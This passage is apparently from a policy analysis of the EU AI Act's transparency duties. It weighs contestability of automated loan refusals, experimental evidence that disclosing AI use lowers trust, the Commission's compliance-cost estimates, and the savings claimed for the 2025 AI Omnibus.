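*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. Recourse takes the refusal as given and consists of advice on what Marta could change about her situation to get a loan next time. To contest the refusal, she has to argue that it was wrong, for instance because she would have repaid the loan. The paper concludes that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are of limited value for contesting a decision.

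"Limited" seems right for Marta. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the attribution of −20 and the counterfactual about the payment would both help her locate the error. The counterfactual about income would lead her to try to earn more money instead. None of them would help her show that a correct record is misleading, for example if she missed the payment because she was in hospital.

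*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes letting people test decisions themselves. Marta could resubmit her data without the missed payment, see that the score rises to 580 and use the result in her appeal. The lender would not have to reveal its formula. But with a formula this simple, four well-chosen queries would reveal every weight, so lenders would want to limit how many queries people can make. Testing the model also would not show how the officer would have decided.

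*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked a group of legal experts, mostly academics, about four loan explanations under the GDPR. The scenario assumed that the bank was telling the truth, which the paper acknowledges is simplistic. But a refused borrower needs to know whether the explanation is true before she can rely on it.

An experiment with applicants would be more informative than further expert opinion. Researchers could plant errors in invented loan files, give participants attributions, counterfactuals, explanation cards or written justifications, and count how many find the error and get the refusal reversed. Some files should contain no error, to check whether the explanations encourage people to complain even when there is no error.

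## Whether transparency builds trust and a larger market

A notice or an explanation that few people read could still help the economy if it made them more willing to accept AI. The Commission relied on an effect of this kind when it proposed the Act. Its economic argument has four premises:

1. Distrust holds back the use of AI.
2. Transparency raises trust.
3. Common rules cost firms less than 27 national regimes would.
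4. These gains exceed the cost of compliance.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft, says that trust increases demand for AI and that legal certainty makes it easier for suppliers to develop products. The Commission estimated the cost of compliance but not how much trust the rules would create. It wrote that the effect on innovation and investment would depend on the balance between higher costs and higher demand, so it had not shown the fourth premise to be true when it proposed the Act.

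The Act could save firms money even if it did not increase trust in AI, provided that member states would otherwise have passed many costly laws of their own.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, while trustworthiness is whether that reliance is justified. Suppose two lenders use credit models, one accurate and the other trained on borrowers from a different country and often wrong. If both publish their test results and borrowers abandon the lender with the inaccurate model, transparency has worked, even if total trust in credit models has fallen.

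If people can't tell the two models apart, they won't pay more for the better one, and its maker has little reason to spend money on testing. The second premise would therefore be more useful as the claim that transparency makes people's trust in a model depend on its quality.

The Act's notices to the public do badly by that standard. A notice that software helps to assess loan applications would be the same for both models, so the better lender gains nothing from it. The instructions that vendors must give deployers are more promising because they include accuracy figures, which a bank can compare before it buys. The bank is also the vendor's customer, and the borrower usually has no say in which model it uses. If transparency enlarges the market for high-risk systems, it will probably do so by helping buyers compare them.

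### Does distrust hold back the use of AI?

In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 20% of EU firms used AI, up from 13.48% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Adoption grew by almost half long before the high-risk rules could have increased trust. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The AI Act and the GDPR apply in both countries, so EU law can't explain the eightfold difference. Distrust might explain part of it, but so might skills, company size and the mix of industries.

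Eurostat also asked firms that had considered AI why they were not using it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that lack of expertise was the most common reason, at 70.31%, and that 53.61% cited legal uncertainty. Only 17.79% thought AI would not be useful. Euronews (2026) lists data privacy concerns as another main barrier. None of these reasons is quite distrust, though worry about privacy comes close.

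The answer on legal uncertainty gives some support to the Commission's argument, but it is ambiguous, because a firm may hesitate either for lack of clear rules or because of a long new law. For now, the AI Act has added to the uncertainty it was supposed to reduce. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the most common difficulty that small and medium-sized firms had with the Act, at 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied.

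Public surveys are also hard to interpret. In a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in February 2025, more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Most people evidently want rules, but they wouldn't necessarily use more AI if they had them.

### What disclosure does to trust

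The best-known experiments contradict the second premise. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants judged people or organisations, including supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, that either disclosed using AI or did not. They consistently had less trust in those that disclosed it. Investors trusted an advertiser 18% less after learning that it had made an advertisement with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

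Disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, though by less. It also reduced trust under the different wordings Schilke and Reimann tested, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann examined the reasons in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026). They give the example of a human resources manager who tells colleagues that she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. They expected the colleagues to doubt, in turn, that this is how people normally do the job, that she is putting in the effort, and that the result reflects her own judgement. An experiment with invented scenarios supported this sequence, and a replication confirmed it.

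These findings apply only partly to the AI Act. Participants judged a person who had handed over some of her own work, and much of the loss of trust came from doubts about her effort and sincerity, whereas few borrowers expect sincerity from a bank's scoring department. The experiments also measured how much people trusted, not whether that trust was deserved. Lower trust can be justified, as when someone learns that the manager barely read the applications.

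The effect may also weaken as disclosure becomes common. If people distrust AI use partly because it seems unusual, a law that makes every chatbot identify itself could make it seem normal. The experiments with mandatory disclosure can't show whether this will happen, because such rules were still new when participants read about them. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the effect will fade.

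The results for news are less negative. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) examined how the level of detail in a disclosure affects readers' trust in articles written with AI. Only some disclosures lowered trust, and readers wanted more transparency even though it could reduce their trust. The second premise requires that disclosure raise trust, which these findings do not show.

The loss of trust from disclosure is still a reason to have a legal duty, though a different one from the Commission's. Suppose disclosure reduces customers' trust in a company by 20% and exposure by a journalist would reduce it by 30% (the second figure is invented). A company that cared only about trust would disclose voluntarily if it thought the risk of exposure was above two thirds. An employer that ranks applicants with software runs a much lower risk, because rejected applicants rarely find out. Without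 a duty, honest employers would lose trust that secretive ones keep.

### Would 27 sets of rules have cost more?

The European Commission calculated the Act's costs against a baseline without national AI laws, so it did not estimate what such laws would have cost. It argued only that conflicting national requirements could cost as much as the Act or more. For comparison, it cited VAT registration, which costs a firm €2,500 to €4,000 a year in each country and €80,000 to €90,000 for the whole EU.

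Suppose the Ghent company sells its hiring program in ten countries and, without the Act, five of them would have passed AI laws that cost €3,000 each to follow. The company would have paid €15,000, compared with the €6,000 to €7,000 that the Commission expects under the Act. A rival that sells only in a country without such a law would have paid nothing. Common rules therefore help exporters and burden some firms that sell only at home. The total saving depends on how many countries would have passed their own laws, which nobody can know because the EU acted first.

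The Commission also cited a forecast by the European Parliament's research service, which expected a common framework to bring €294.9 billion in extra GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That forecast dates from 2020 and concerned an ethics framework that also covered robotics and related technologies, so it is weak evidence about the law the EU adopted.

Duplication is easiest to count in supervision. The European Commission assumed that member states would need at least 117 full-time staff to oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models, ten in each of ten countries and one in each of the others. It expected the AI Office to need 55, which would save €3.7 million a year. That supports the third premise, but the saving is tiny. Most other systems remain under national authorities, and 57% of the firms that answered a Commission survey expected fragmented supervision to be a challenge.

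### What compliance costs

The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and it divided the cost of compliance into five items.

| Item | Cost per system | Treatment in the 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Included |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Included |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Included |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Left out, since competent firms do this anyway |
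| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, since the user pays |

The three included items cost €10,780 in total. About three quarters of that is for documentation and information, the items closest to transparency. The European Commission then subtracted roughly a third for work that firms would do without the law, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. Some systems also need an outside assessment, which costs €3,000 to €7,500.

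All five items together come to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. DataGuidance reported the same share in *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, an article on the support study behind the Commission's assessment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is part of the US foundation ITIF, estimated much higher totals than the Commission. According to Tech Monitor, it predicted that compliance would cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025 and reduce European investment in AI by 20%. The Commission called these estimates "largely overstated" and objected that most AI would not be high-risk.

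The highest forecast of EU investment in AI for 2025 was about €65 billion, and the Commission guessed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk.

| Costs counted | If all AI had to comply | If only high-risk AI had to |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's reduced figure | About €3 billion | €100–500 million |
| All five items | About €11 billion | About €0.6–1.7 billion |

The think tank's total is close to the €11 billion in the table, and the Commission's is in the opposite corner of the table. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what share of AI has to comply. The Commission was right about this, because the Act regulates particular uses and leaves most AI alone. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had co-written the support study, made the same point about the critics' claim that €3.4 trillion of economic activity was high-risk. In education, for example, the draft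 covered only systems that assess students or decide on admission.

The critics had a better case on quality management systems. They estimated that a small business that had to set one up could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, a figure that CEPS also considered too high. Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the Commission left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but the Ghent company has never sold a product under EU safety law and may have to start from scratch.

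In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) fault the Commission for excluding some of the costs in its own support study, and the Center for Data Innovation for apparently missing that the two documents differ.

Oversight by deployers may well be the largest cost. The Commission put it at €5,000 to €8,000 a year per deployer, or about a tenth of one employee's time. If 100 employers use the Ghent program, oversight would cost them €500,000 to €800,000 a year in total, while the company spends €7,000 once. Some of those employers would have had a recruiter check the rankings anyway, so the Act does not cause the whole expense.

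The fourth premise is plausible for a product with many buyers. If each new customer brings the Ghent company €2,000 in profit a year, and the CE marking persuades four more employers to buy, the company recovers the €7,000 in under a year. A developer that builds one system for one client cannot recover the cost this way. The burden also depends on the firm's size, because €7,000 is about a tenth of the average yearly value added of a firm with fewer than ten employees, but trivial for a large firm.

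### AI products that reach the EU late

Companies have kept some AI products out of the EU, an effect that the 2021 estimate did not include. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would not bring its new AI version of Siri to iPhones and iPads in the EU for the time being. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and said that regulators had rejected all its proposals, though this is one side's account of a dispute. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) adds that users in China would also have to wait.

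The following month, Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported on research that linked slower launches of large language models to data protection law. Both examples concern other EU laws, so neither is evidence against the AI Act. Its high-risk rules have not yet applied to any hiring or credit product. They may have discouraged companies from developing one, but a list of delays would not include products that were never built.

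No study isolates the AI Act's effect on trust, adoption or investment. The EU passed several digital laws within a few years, and they apply in every member state, so no EU country can serve as a comparison. From December 2027, researchers could compare the pricing of life insurance, which is on the high-risk list, with that of car insurance, which is not.

### What the AI Omnibus saves

In November 2025, the Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The legislators then changed several of the measures included in that estimate.

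| Proposed change | Claimed saving per year | Outcome in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty on AI literacy | €222.75 million | Firms keep a softer duty |
| Delay high-risk rules until standards or other support exist | €68–204 million | Delay to fixed dates |
| Central supervision of some systems | €3.7 million, for authorities | Adopted, with exceptions |
| Simpler documentation for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million | Adopted |
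| End registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | Registration stays, with a shorter form |

The largest estimated saving is based on a guess that the literacy duty would cost each of 222,750 firms €1,000 a year. The final law only softened the duty, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, so much of that saving may never appear. Without the literacy and registration items, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million.

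The estimated saving from the delay depends on a small survey. The European Commission received 44 responses from firms that had pledged to comply early, and respondents chose which sections to answer. If standards were missing, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The others gave no figure. One gets the Commission's average of 34% by taking 80% for the first group, the midpoints for the next two and zero for everyone else. Leaving out the firms that gave no figure would raise the average to 57%, so the Commission may have understated the effect. But the delay has fixed dates, so firms will face the extra cost if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

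The German AI Association cites a much larger figure, savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, in support of the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), that figure covers the whole digital package, including changes to rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings while ignoring costs. Its clearest example is the plan to end registration, which would have saved each company about €100 but weakened public oversight. Governments would also have had to pay for the training that firms no longer provided.

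### Was the delay justified?

The strongest business argument for lighter rules concerns timing. In the Commission's consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle. A firm that has to comply without a standard must choose its own tests, pay for legal advice and perhaps start again when the standard appears. Small firms have the least money for this. The German AI Association welcomed the Omnibus as relief from disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller companies. But respondents from all groups, including businesses, asked the Commission for targeted changes rather than a major overhaul.

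Consumer associations and other NGOs replied that slowing down would discourage firms from investing in compliance. The Jacques Delors Centre adds that companies that had prepared for August 2026 may now have to pay a second time, and will have a reason to wait the next time the EU sets a deadline. It also doubts that looser rules mainly help European firms, since large foreign technology companies have more lawyers to exploit any loopholes.

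The Commission argued in 2021 that people need enforceable rules before they trust AI, yet the EU has postponed those rules by 16 months while AI spreads quickly. The Commission conceded that the benefits for fundamental rights could come later, but considered this proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been unworkable or extremely costly. It did not estimate the effect on trust, and nobody has measured whether the delay reduced it. Applying the rules on time would also have built little trust if most firms could not follow them.

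The critics have a stronger argument about the exemption for older systems. The delay gave vendors 16 more months to launch hiring programs that qualify for the exemption, and the Act may never protect the applicants those programs rank.
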